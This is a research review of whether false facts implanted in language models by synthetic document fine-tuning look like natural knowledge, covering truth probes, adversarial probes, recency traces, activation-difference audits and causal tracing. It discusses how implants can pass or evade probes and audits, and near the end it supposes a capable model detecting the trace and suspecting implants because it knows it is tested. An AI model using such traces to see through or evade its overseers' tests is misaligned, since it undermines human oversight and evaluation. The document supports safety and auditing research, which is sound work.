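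Role-play prompts have a weaker effect than prompts that argue for a fact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They probed false statements that each character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. With a system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test. The probe scores for the character's beliefs rose slightly relative to those for the other falsehoods, but the two stayed close, and the beliefs did not reach the range of true statements.

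The difference from Slocum and colleagues' results probably comes from the prompts. A prompt telling the model that it is Darwin contains no evidence that the aether exists, while a prompt full of supporting detail about 450°F ovens does contain evidence for its claim. The scoring method is a less likely cause, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results barely changed when they rescored the statements using Slocum and colleagues' method.

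The same experiments provide some evidence that the probe measures something related to behaviour. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the probe score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where ordinary falsehoods average 0 and truths average 1. The models defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. Open Character Training, a more intensive method that also trains the model on descriptions of itself in character, raised the score by 0.12, and the models defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The link also held weakly for individual statements. The models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average on the probe and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

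### Is there one truth direction?

Applying a probe trained on airlines and plants to a claim about cakes assumes that the model represents truth in the same way across these topics. Researchers disagree about how far this holds. They usually measure how well a probe transfers to new topics with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scores give 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

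Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue against a single truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on seven question sets to predict whether a model had answered correctly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's sets, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own. A probe trained on six of the sets did not match one trained on the seventh.

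These probes classify the model's own answers, whereas an implant test classifies statements that researchers supply. A probe for correct answers might also partly detect how difficult each question is. Still, if truth directions are this specific, a failed transfer is weak evidence against an implant. The probe may label "gravity follows an inverse cube law" false because it doesn't work on physics. A pass would be more informative, because a probe that doesn't work on baking has no obvious reason to label the implanted oven temperature true and the real one false.

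In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds. None worked on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, or on statements that followed a request to pretend to be dishonest (AUROC about 0.55). But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

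To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with a modified cosine:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √((*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives how much they vary along each direction. The ordinary cosine counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100. For example, two invented probes, (1, 3) and (1, −3), have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the modified cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, and the two probes would classify most statements the same way.

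The modified cosine predicted AUROC across pairs of domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The fit is less surprising than it looks, because the modified cosine is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Each domain's own probe separates true statements from false ones nearly perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also separate them. The claim that a general truth direction exists rests on the probe trained on all domains, not on this fit. The fit does show that a low ordinary cosine, which Azizian and colleagues relied on for part of their case, is a poor guide to whether two probes track different things.

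On this account, if an implanted fact fails the probe, researchers should retrain the probe on a much wider mix of statements before drawing conclusions. A pass is also ambiguous if the probe was trained on a narrow mix, because its direction may combine a general truth signal with signals that apply to only a few domains.

The dishonesty prompts are also relevant to prompted facts. In that test set, a true statement counts as the lie because the user has asked for falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the prompt would score near 1. The score of about 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that a prompt can disturb what a truth probe measures.

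### Layers, negation and format

Even for simple facts, the choice of layer can reverse how a probe classifies statements. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was close to 0. These probes had learned a direction that depended on whether the sentence contained "not". By the middle layers, the probes had learned a direction that works for both forms.

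When a probe classifies an implanted claim as true at an early layer, it may be responding to the claim's wording rather than its truth. Testing the negated claim too is a simple way to check for this. If the probe classifies both "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes do not bake at 450°F" as true, it isn't detecting truth on this topic.

A probe can also fail on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. On claims about five cities, its AUROC was only 0.57, although a probe trained directly on those claims reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information that the first probe didn't detect. The same problem could arise when researchers probe the consequences of an implant. The claim that bakeries spend more on oven maintenance takes more working out than the claim that cakes bake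 at 450°F, so a probe might classify it as false even if the model fully represents the implanted claim as true.

Probes also depend on the text surrounding a statement. Probes trained on simple factual statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" were nearly at right angles to those trained on the statements alone. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B when the same kinds of statement appeared in chat format, though it reached 0.92 at layer 56. Slocum and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training and testing on multiple-choice items in chat format, but their main result therefore covers only one format at one layer.

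Fine-tuning can also move the truth direction. After Open Character Training, the probes that Sturgeon and colleagues retrained had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original probe. A probe from the unmodified model could reject an implant because the direction has moved, so researchers should train the probe on the edited model, as Slocum and colleagues did. Related detectors can also be much less accurate on fine-tuned models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie.

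### Effects on neighbouring statements

Learning a fact should also change how a model represents the fact's implications. One set of experiments tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. SDF gave each model one of three egregious implants: the cake instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location. A difference-of-means probe at the middle layer, trained on statements about Spanish–English translation, then estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the 8B model, it averaged 93.5% accuracy on ordinary statements.

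Each implant had 20 "downstream" statements that it should make more likely, and their 20 negations. After the dwarf-planet implant, for instance, the model should find it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. The table gives the probe's average probabilities before and after training.

| Implant | Model | Implanted claim | Downstream statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
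| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Variable arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Variable arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

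Training raised the probability of the implanted claim every time, but how much this shows depends on the starting value. The probe gave the dwarf planet claim at least 0.85 before any training, so its acceptance afterwards shows very little. In the 3B model, the probe also gave 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic varies by location, more likely because it works poorly on this topic than because the model believed the claim. By contrast, the probability of the cake claim in the 8B model rose fivefold but still ended just below 0.5, so a test that reported only true or false would have missed a large change.

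Scores for the neighbouring statements changed less reliably. Variable arithmetic gave the clearest pattern in both models. Scores rose for downstream statements and fell for their negations, as coherence requires. In the 8B model, the cake and dwarf-planet implants barely affected the downstream statements, even though the implanted claims gained probability. In the 3B model, the change spread more widely, but scores also shifted for unrelated statements that should not have changed, so some of the apparent generalisation may be general disturbance.

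The implants also made the probe worse at separating ordinary truths from falsehoods. In the 8B model, the gap between its average probabilities for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Retraining the probe after fine-tuning didn't restore the gap, so a shift in the truth direction wasn't the whole cause. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap intact, which suggests that the false content narrowed it. But training on a set of mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject matter can have much the same effect. In the 3B model, the gap narrowed because the average probability of false statements rose by 0.06 to 0.10, so an implanted claim might gain that much without the model having accepted it.

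### How much a pass or a fail is worth

A pass means that, at one layer and in one format, the probe classifies the implanted statement with ordinary truths and the reference fact with falsehoods. This is evidence against the idea that the model is repeating a claim it still represents as plainly false in that context. It doesn't show that the model will keep the fact when given a reason to doubt it. A persuasive system prompt is also enough to pass the test without any change to the weights. Testing whether some other direction still distinguishes the implanted statement from ordinary truths requires probes trained on implanted facts.

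If the probe rejects an implanted fact, the result needs two checks before it can be interpreted. First, in the unmodified model, the probe should classify the reference answer as true and the implanted one as false. Second, a probe retrained on the edited model should still accept natural facts matched for topic and format. If both checks pass and the retrained probe rejects the implant in both plain and negated wording, the best explanation is that the model doesn't represent the implant as true in the way it represents ordinary facts. This may well apply to the egregious facts, since they also do worst when the model is challenged, though some of them are on subjects such as arithmetic, where probes transfer poorly.

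An implanted fact can be represented like natural knowledge even if a probe rejects it, because probes reject some natural truths too. But if a probe accepts a group of implanted facts much less often than their matched controls, that is good evidence that the two are represented differently. Acceptance matters most when researchers use implanted facts to test lie detectors or to simulate a real belief.

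## Whether any probe can tell implanted facts from natural ones

A ready-made truth probe checks one direction in the model's activations, which researchers choose using ordinary statements before they look at any implanted facts. An implanted fact can score as true along that direction and still differ from natural facts along another. A stricter criterion is that no linear probe, whatever its direction, can tell implanted falsehoods from true statements better than chance on facts that weren't used to fit it.

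The probe must also work on new facts, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of a few dozen training examples. Ordinary truth probes have to meet the same condition for the same reason.

Researchers test this criterion by training an adversarial probe to tell implanted facts from natural ones. If the probe can identify implanted facts outside its training set, then a direction in the model's representations separates them from natural facts, and they fail the criterion.

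### The adversarial-probe experiment

Slocum and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true implants, using 20 untouched topics as natural controls. The implants took about 1.6 million synthetic documents in all, so to save computation the researchers used this smaller model instead of their usual 70B one and left out the web pages they normally mix in.

For each of the 60 topics, the probe had to classify the correct answer as true and an incorrect one as false, using activations from layer 15 of 32. For the cake implant, for example, it had to label 350°F true and 450°F false, the reverse of what the model had just learned. The researchers trained the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic.

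The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including the subtle and egregious ones. It missed all the false facts about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff. It was also accurate on untouched topics and implanted truths, so it was not just labeling every implanted claim as false.

A simplified example shows what the implanted truths add. It assumes that the implants worked completely, so the model marks each implanted answer as true (+1) and the rival answer as false (−1). It also assumes that training left a trace of 1 on every statement about an implanted topic.

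| Statement | Truth mark | Trace | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched topic, true answer | +1 | 0 | True |
| Untouched topic, false answer | −1 | 0 | False |
| False implant, implanted answer | +1 | 1 | False |
| False implant, reference answer | −1 | 1 | True |
| True implant, implanted answer | +1 | 1 | True |
| True implant, rival answer | −1 | 1 | False |

An implanted answer has the same coordinates whether the implant is false or true, but the correct labels are opposite, so no probe can get both right. To detect false implants in this design, a probe needs some other difference between them and true implants, and it found one for the less plausible facts. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggested that such a probe relies partly on how surprising a claim sounds, and the synthetic documents contain many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The probe is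 therefore not necessarily detecting doubt.

The test was easier for the after-cutoff facts, because they contradict nothing the model had read. The three before-cutoff facts that went undetected are better evidence that SDF can replace an old fact without leaving a difference that a probe can find.

Without the implanted truths in its training data, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff facts, but two of the five still passed to a substantial degree, as did all the after-cutoff facts. SDF therefore leaves a trace that helps identify some implants, but this probe could not identify all of them.

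The probe's linear form may be part of the reason. Without the two rows for true implants, the table no longer contains a contradiction, but a linear probe still fails on it. The two statements labeled "true" have coordinates (+1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the two labeled "false" have coordinates (−1, 0) and (+1, 1). Both pairs add up to (0, 1), so a linear probe gives them the same total score. To classify all four statements correctly, it would have to give the first pair a positive total and the second pair a negative one. A slightly more complex rule, which reverses the truth mark whenever the trace is present, classifies all four correctly. An implant can therefore pass every linear probe of this kind while carrying an obvious trace.

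### What twenty facts can rule out

The experiment was also small. The probe's training data included false implants on only 19 or 20 topics. Each topic can supply many statements, but they share a subject, so the number of independent examples is closer to the number of topics.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a trace shifts false implants by δ standard deviations along one direction, while facts of both kinds vary independently by one standard deviation along each of *D* directions. If a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on *n* facts of each kind, its accuracy on new facts is about

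Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 2*D*/*n*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 2*D*/*n* comes from accidental differences between the two samples, which the probe mistakes for part of the trace. With δ = 2 and *D* = 1,000, a probe pointing in exactly the right direction would be 84% accurate. A probe trained on 20 facts of each kind would reach only 58%, and one trained on 2,000 would reach 81%.

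Real activations don't vary so evenly, and Slocum and colleagues used a different kind of probe, so the figures are only illustrative. But an experiment with 20 false implants can easily miss a trace that would be clear with 2,000. Its positive results are more reliable, because if a probe can detect egregious facts after so few examples, the difference is probably large.

The search also covered only one layer. An implanted fact that probes miss at layer 15 could be easy to detect at layer 25, after the model has compared the claim with more of its stored knowledge.

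### A direction for how recently a model learned something

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used far more examples. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so that the model couldn't draw on facts learned in earlier training. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each. Afterwards, they asked about each alias using a question that wasn't in the training data, such as what the alias stands for, and recorded the model's activations.

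The researchers averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a plane, where they lay close to a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people it wasn't trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. When the researchers mixed all the groups together from the start, accuracy was 50%, so the probe was not detecting differences in the groups' contents.

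The effect also appeared with LoRA, the fine-tuning method Slocum and colleagues used for their SDF models. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA, a probe separated the first group from the last with about 85% accuracy.

Later training weakens the trace without removing it. The researchers trained the six-stage model for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, so nothing in this training favored keeping the groups separate. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell to about 63%.

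A group's position along this direction depends on both how recently the model trained on it and how much, so the direction doesn't simply record when the model first saw it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end. When they trained on one group for 15 passes instead of five, it moved further towards the same end. SDF facts are both recent and heavily trained, since the model learns them last and from tens of thousands of documents.

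The model's confidence may contribute to the trace the probe detects, but it doesn't account for most of it. The researchers matched early and late examples on seven statistics of the model's output, including its entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and separately on six statistics of the activations, such as their size. At most token positions, matching reduced the probe's accuracy little more than discarding the same number of examples at random did.

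The 90% figure applies to people who first appeared in the fine-tuning data, whereas the cake implant adds a new claim about a subject already covered in earlier training. In a further experiment, two training stages covered the same people but used different questions about them. Probes could identify which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and that signal disappeared after mixed training. The trace therefore seems to attach to subjects more than to individual claims. For the cake implant, it might be as strong for 350°F as for 450°F, as in the simplified table, and so be hard for a linear truth probe to use. An implant about an invented company would probably be easier to detect.

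### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a mark on text that has nothing to do with the implanted fact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of general text. At the middle layer, they computed

δ̄ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before fine-tuning)

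for each of the first five token positions *j*. If fine-tuning had changed only what the model does with its special topic, these averages should contain nothing about that topic.

The researchers interpreted each average difference in three ways. They used the logit lens, which passes the difference through the model's final step, where activations are turned into words. They used Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, so that the model's next word shows what the difference stands for. They also used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

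The experiments covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. SDF had implanted false facts in 20 of them. The others included models trained on bad advice, models trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and a model that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Between 20% and 80% of the top words from Patchscope related to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the organism and model. For one model fine-tuned on cake baking, the top word was "Culinary", and steering made the model respond to an unrelated request with text about baking methods.

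The researchers tested how useful these readings were by giving them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the models. The agent identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no readings. *Diff Mining* (2026) also found words about cake baking, but by comparing the two models' output scores instead of their activations.

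Ordinary learning does not seem to leave such a trace. Minder and colleagues found little or none when they applied the same method to models with broad chat training. They suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If all the synthetic documents are about cakes, a model can predict them better by always favouring text about baking. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ̄ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted the synthetic documents less well. Two of the three models also got better at predicting general web text, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting.

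Mixing in unrelated text reduced the trace. With 40,000 synthetic documents, adding even 4,000 web texts made a large difference, and adding 40,000 meant the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the grade for naming the core topic. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text that removed the trace also weakened the implanted fact. How well this remedy works may depend on which text researchers add. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use these differences to score how natural an organism's activations are. They still found artefacts in SDF cake models and advise against adding chat data indiscriminately.

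This kind of trace and the kind an adversarial probe looks for can occur separately. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ̄ to every activation. For two statements with original activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, the difference in a probe's scores is *w*·(*h*₁ + δ̄) − *w*·(*h*₂ + δ̄), which equals *w*·(*h*₁ − *h*₂). The shift cancels, so a probe that compares facts within the fine-tuned model can't detect it, but an auditor who has the original model can see it at once. An implant can therefore pass the adversarial test and still be detected in an audit.

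SDF can also change how a model represents the natural facts used as controls. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that SDF on a finished chat model can make it worse at distinguishing real entities from made-up ones. After one set of SDF runs, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. A linear probe also separated real and made-up entities much less clearly. If SDF makes a model represent ordinary falsehoods more like truths, an implant can look more like natural knowledge partly because the representation of natural knowledge has changed.

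In a separate experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of documents before its chat training. The model came to believe in the invented entities those documents described, but its belief in unrelated made-up entities rose by only 5 percentage points. At least some of the differences between implanted and natural facts therefore come from doing SDF at the end of training, rather than from the synthetic documents themselves.

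### From distinguishable to disbelieved

If a probe can pick out a fact as implanted, we can conclude that the model doubts that fact only if the difference the probe found is the kind that doubt would make.

Probes can detect some facts implanted by direct weight editing. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) compared edited and unedited facts in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Before editing, the last-layer activations for the two sets of facts looked alike. After edits with ROME, a single linear direction separated them well. The separation was weaker with MEMIT, a related editor for large batches, and absent with two editors that use a trained network to compute the weight changes. The paper attributes the separation to the models' high confidence in the edited facts, so it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of disbelief.

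Training order raises the same problem. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the aliases in the sixth group were no less believable than those in the first, yet a probe could distinguish the groups. Pretrained models may already have a direction that encodes when they learned each natural fact. When the researchers fine-tuned several copies of the model separately on different aliases, the lines through the group averages ran roughly parallel, which would be odd if each run had created its own direction. If pretrained models do have this direction, a fact learned in the last week of pretraining would stand out from one learned at the start without being any less believed.

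This kind of difference is a training-history trace, which is evidence about where a fact came from. The main adversarial experiment included implanted truths, which help separate such a trace from disbelief. Its detections are therefore better evidence of doubt than those from the variant without implanted truths, though differences in the documents' tone could also explain them.

A more direct approach is to look for disbelief itself, as Sutradhar and Roger did by applying the Jacobian lens to versions of Qwen3-8B they had trained with ordinary SDF. When these models answered questions about their implanted facts, words like "false" came up about as rarely as when a model honestly recalled true facts. The words came up clearly more often for false facts the same models had not been trained on, so SDF had not just made the models worse at registering falsehoods in general.

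This is good evidence that a model can hold an implanted fact without tacitly labelling it false, even if SDF leaves a trace elsewhere in its activations. However, the lens picks up only content the model is close to putting into words, and the researchers fitted it on the original model, not on the fine-tuned ones. It could miss a doubt that takes some other form, such as treating the fact as a hypothetical.

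The evidence that models disbelieve implanted facts is stronger when those facts are egregiously false. Adversarial probes detect them, ordinary truth probes classify the worst of them as false, and models tend to recognise them as false when asked to criticise them. A trace left by training would not explain the last two findings.

### Could a model grow suspicious of the trace?

Even if a trace is unrelated to doubt at first, a capable model with knowledge of how SDF works might treat it as evidence that someone implanted the fact.

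Models can learn to detect such a trace. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned aliases in two stages and fine-tuned it to identify the stage in which it had learned each alias. On aliases not used in the fine-tuning, it was right 79.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model needed this fine-tuning to identify the stage, and the researchers don't claim that models use the trace in normal operation. They ask whether a model that found one implanted fact could use the trace to find others from the same training run.

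Knowing that a fact is recent is weak evidence that it is false, however, because most of what a model learns late in training is true. Suppose a model could flag implanted facts with 90% sensitivity and wrongly flagged 10% of natural ones, and suppose one fact in 1,000 was an implant. The probability that a flagged fact was an implant would be

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009

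or less than 1%. A sensible model would keep believing almost everything it flagged. But if it had reason to think that one in ten of the facts under discussion was an implant, the probability would be 50%. Telling a model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false gives it a reason of this sort. Most SDF facts in Llama 3.3 70B survived that prompt, so current models of this kind either don't read the trace or don't draw the inference. A stronger model might do both, and a model that knows it is a frequent subject of safety tests could start with a higher estimate of how many of its beliefs are implants.

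Implanted facts most need to be indistinguishable from natural ones when they are used to test methods for finding hidden behaviour. A linear probe at one layer is too weak a check for this use, because those methods can also exploit traces that are visible only by comparison with the original model. At a minimum, researchers should also compare the model's activations on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning.

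When an implant has to simulate a real belief, the model can't compare its activations with those of its earlier self, but it may be able to detect that a topic is unusually recent or prominent. For now, such a trace seems tolerable if the model keeps the belief when directly challenged, though researchers would have to repeat the challenge with each more capable model.

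## Whether implanted facts are stored and retrieved in the same places

Different parts of the network can produce an implanted fact and a natural one even when no probe distinguishes them. Location tests find the layers and token positions on which the model's answer depends, then compare them for the two kinds of fact.

### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. Researchers often liken the feedforward network to a lookup table for facts.

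Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how these parts work together when a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, mostly through the feedforward networks, the last token of the subject ("Music") gathers many facts associated with Beats Music.
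2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at that last token use the relation to extract the matching answer from the enriched subject.

The researchers tested GPT-J and a large version of GPT-2 on about 1,200 facts that each model recalled correctly. To check the first step, they translated the activation at the subject's last token into words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

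To check the order of the other two steps, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a short run of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The researchers saw the third step in about 70% of predictions, so even naturally learned facts aren't always retrieved through all three steps.

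Activation patching supports a similar picture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used a version called causal tracing, which compares three runs. The numbers below come from an example in later work:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001.
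3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy in the clean activation at one token and layer, or a few neighbouring layers, and measure how far the probability recovers.

The size of the effect is

(*p*_restored − *p*_corrupted) / (*p*_clean − *p*_corrupted)

which is 0 if restoring the activation does nothing and 1 if it brings the answer back completely. If the probability recovered to 0.47, for instance, the effect would be about 0.51, and that token and layer would count as a causal locus for the fact.

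Averaged over many facts, causal tracing finds one site at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, where the feedforward networks contribute most, and another at the position of the answer in the upper layers, where attention contributes most. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual facts don't show the expected pattern.

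### What an implanted fact has to match

Under the location criterion, an implanted fact should depend on the same layers and token positions as matched natural facts, and the activations there should be interchangeable.

Suppose a model learned the lead actor of film A in ordinary training, and researchers implanted a false lead actor for film B. The researchers then copy the activation at the last token of B's title into the same place in a prompt about A. If the model names B's actor as reliably as it does when both facts were learned naturally, its later layers handle the implanted fact's activation the same way as a natural one's. This is a stricter test than comparing locations, because two facts could use the same layer but encode their answers differently.

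Both tests need a prompt with a clear subject and a short answer. "The right oven temperature for cakes is" works, but a long story like the one about the Kansas vote has to be split into several prompts. The model should also be about equally sure of the implanted and natural facts being compared. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* notes that tracing tends to locate facts more sharply when the model is confident about them. After training on 40,000 documents, a model could easily be more confident about an implanted fact than about most natural ones.

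### Swapping weights instead of activations

Activation patching has a weakness as a way to locate new knowledge. An activation at layer 17 contains everything that earlier layers added at that token. If copying it restores an answer, layer 17 may have retrieved the fact, or it may only have passed on what layer 5 retrieved. Patching also overwrites the original activation, including information that later layers may need to find the answer.

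Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this by leaving the activations alone and swapping the weights that process them:

1. Fine-tune a copy of a pretrained model on new facts and keep the original.
2. Choose the tokens at which the fine-tuned weights should operate. It is also possible to choose only some of the weights, such as the feedforward networks of the upper layers.
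3. Feed the prompt to the original model one token at a time. At each chosen token, swap in the fine-tuned weights, process the token, and swap the original weights back.
4. Save what attention needs from each token, so that later tokens can look back at it even though different weights produced it.
5. Check whether the right answer is among the five most likely next tokens.

For the main experiment, they invented 1,000 films starring real actors. They described each film using ten templates, five in the style of an article and five shorter ones, many of them questions and answers. They then trained four small models on the texts: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL. A typical test prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", where the first entity is "Brad Pitt" and the last token is "with".

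| Tokens that get the fine-tuned weights | Recall of the new facts |
|---|---|
| First entity and last token | Nearly as good as in the fully fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| First entity only | Partial, and good for some models and prompts |
| Last token only | Partial, and much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
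| Everything except the first entity and last token | Near zero, like the original model |

The model can therefore retrieve a new fact by two routes. On the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add the fact while the model processes the actor's name, and the model's ordinary mechanisms extract it later. On the recall route, the original weights process the name, so the activations there contain nothing about the new film, but the fine-tuned weights at the last token can still produce the co-star.

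The pattern was similar when the actors were also invented, and when the researchers shuffled the casts of real films. The shuffled casts are the closest to a false implant, because the model had to learn casts that contradicted its earlier training. In a more natural test, the researchers trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewordings of each. The two positions together again restored nearly all the recall, but each route was weaker alone. Gentler training mixed with ordinary text also weakened the separate routes.

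Nief and colleagues narrowed down the route a model uses to recall new facts by exploiting the fact that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't answer questions that run from B to A. They trained one model on a single direction, so that it learned the form of the task but not the tested answers, and another on both directions. Then they moved parts of the second model into the first. In Gemma and Llama, most of the new knowledge transferred when they moved, at the last token, the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers and the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads.

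This differs somewhat from findings on natural facts. Geva and colleagues found that disabling attention damaged recall more than disabling the feedforward networks. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to method, since disabling a part destroys information and swapping its weights doesn't. But Geva and colleagues studied natural facts, while Nief and colleagues studied fine-tuned ones, so a real difference between the two kinds of fact could also explain the results.

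All the grafted facts came from fine-tuning, so there is no baseline for how much a natural fact relies on enrichment or recall. Grafting natural facts would provide one, but it would require a copy of the model from just before it learned the fact. This seems feasible for Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its original training, though weights from checkpoints far apart in training might not work together.

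Without a baseline, the match in token positions is weak evidence that implanted and natural facts are alike. In a prompt as short as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", only the name identifies the fact and only the last token can produce the answer, so almost any fact would probably depend on those two positions, however the model learned it. The split between the two routes would be more informative, because an implant that relies on recall alone leaves the subject's own activations unchanged.

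### Facts a model can recall but not use

Where a model stores a fact can matter even if it recalls the fact perfectly. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned models learned facts almost without error but could rarely combine two of them.

The facts came from two parts of a knowledge base called STaRK, one biomedical (STaRK-Prime) and one about academic papers (STaRK-MAG). Before training, the models correctly answered only about 4% to 6% of questions about them. In one example, a model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. In the test, it must name the drug that targets the proteins expressed in the embryo, without writing out the step in between.

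The researchers examined the failures with a method they call self-patching:

1. Run the two-step question through the fine-tuned model and save the activations at the first entity ("embryo") from one layer.
2. Run the same question again, and at another layer replace that entity's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish, and record whether the answer is now right.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers.

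Unlike causal tracing, self-patching doesn't require a run in which the model gets the answer right, so it can be used on questions the model gets wrong. It also adds no outside information, because everything it moves comes from the model's own processing of the question.

| Model and data | Recall of single facts | Two-step questions | Two-step, after the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, STaRK-Prime | 0.998 | 0.078 | 0.440 |
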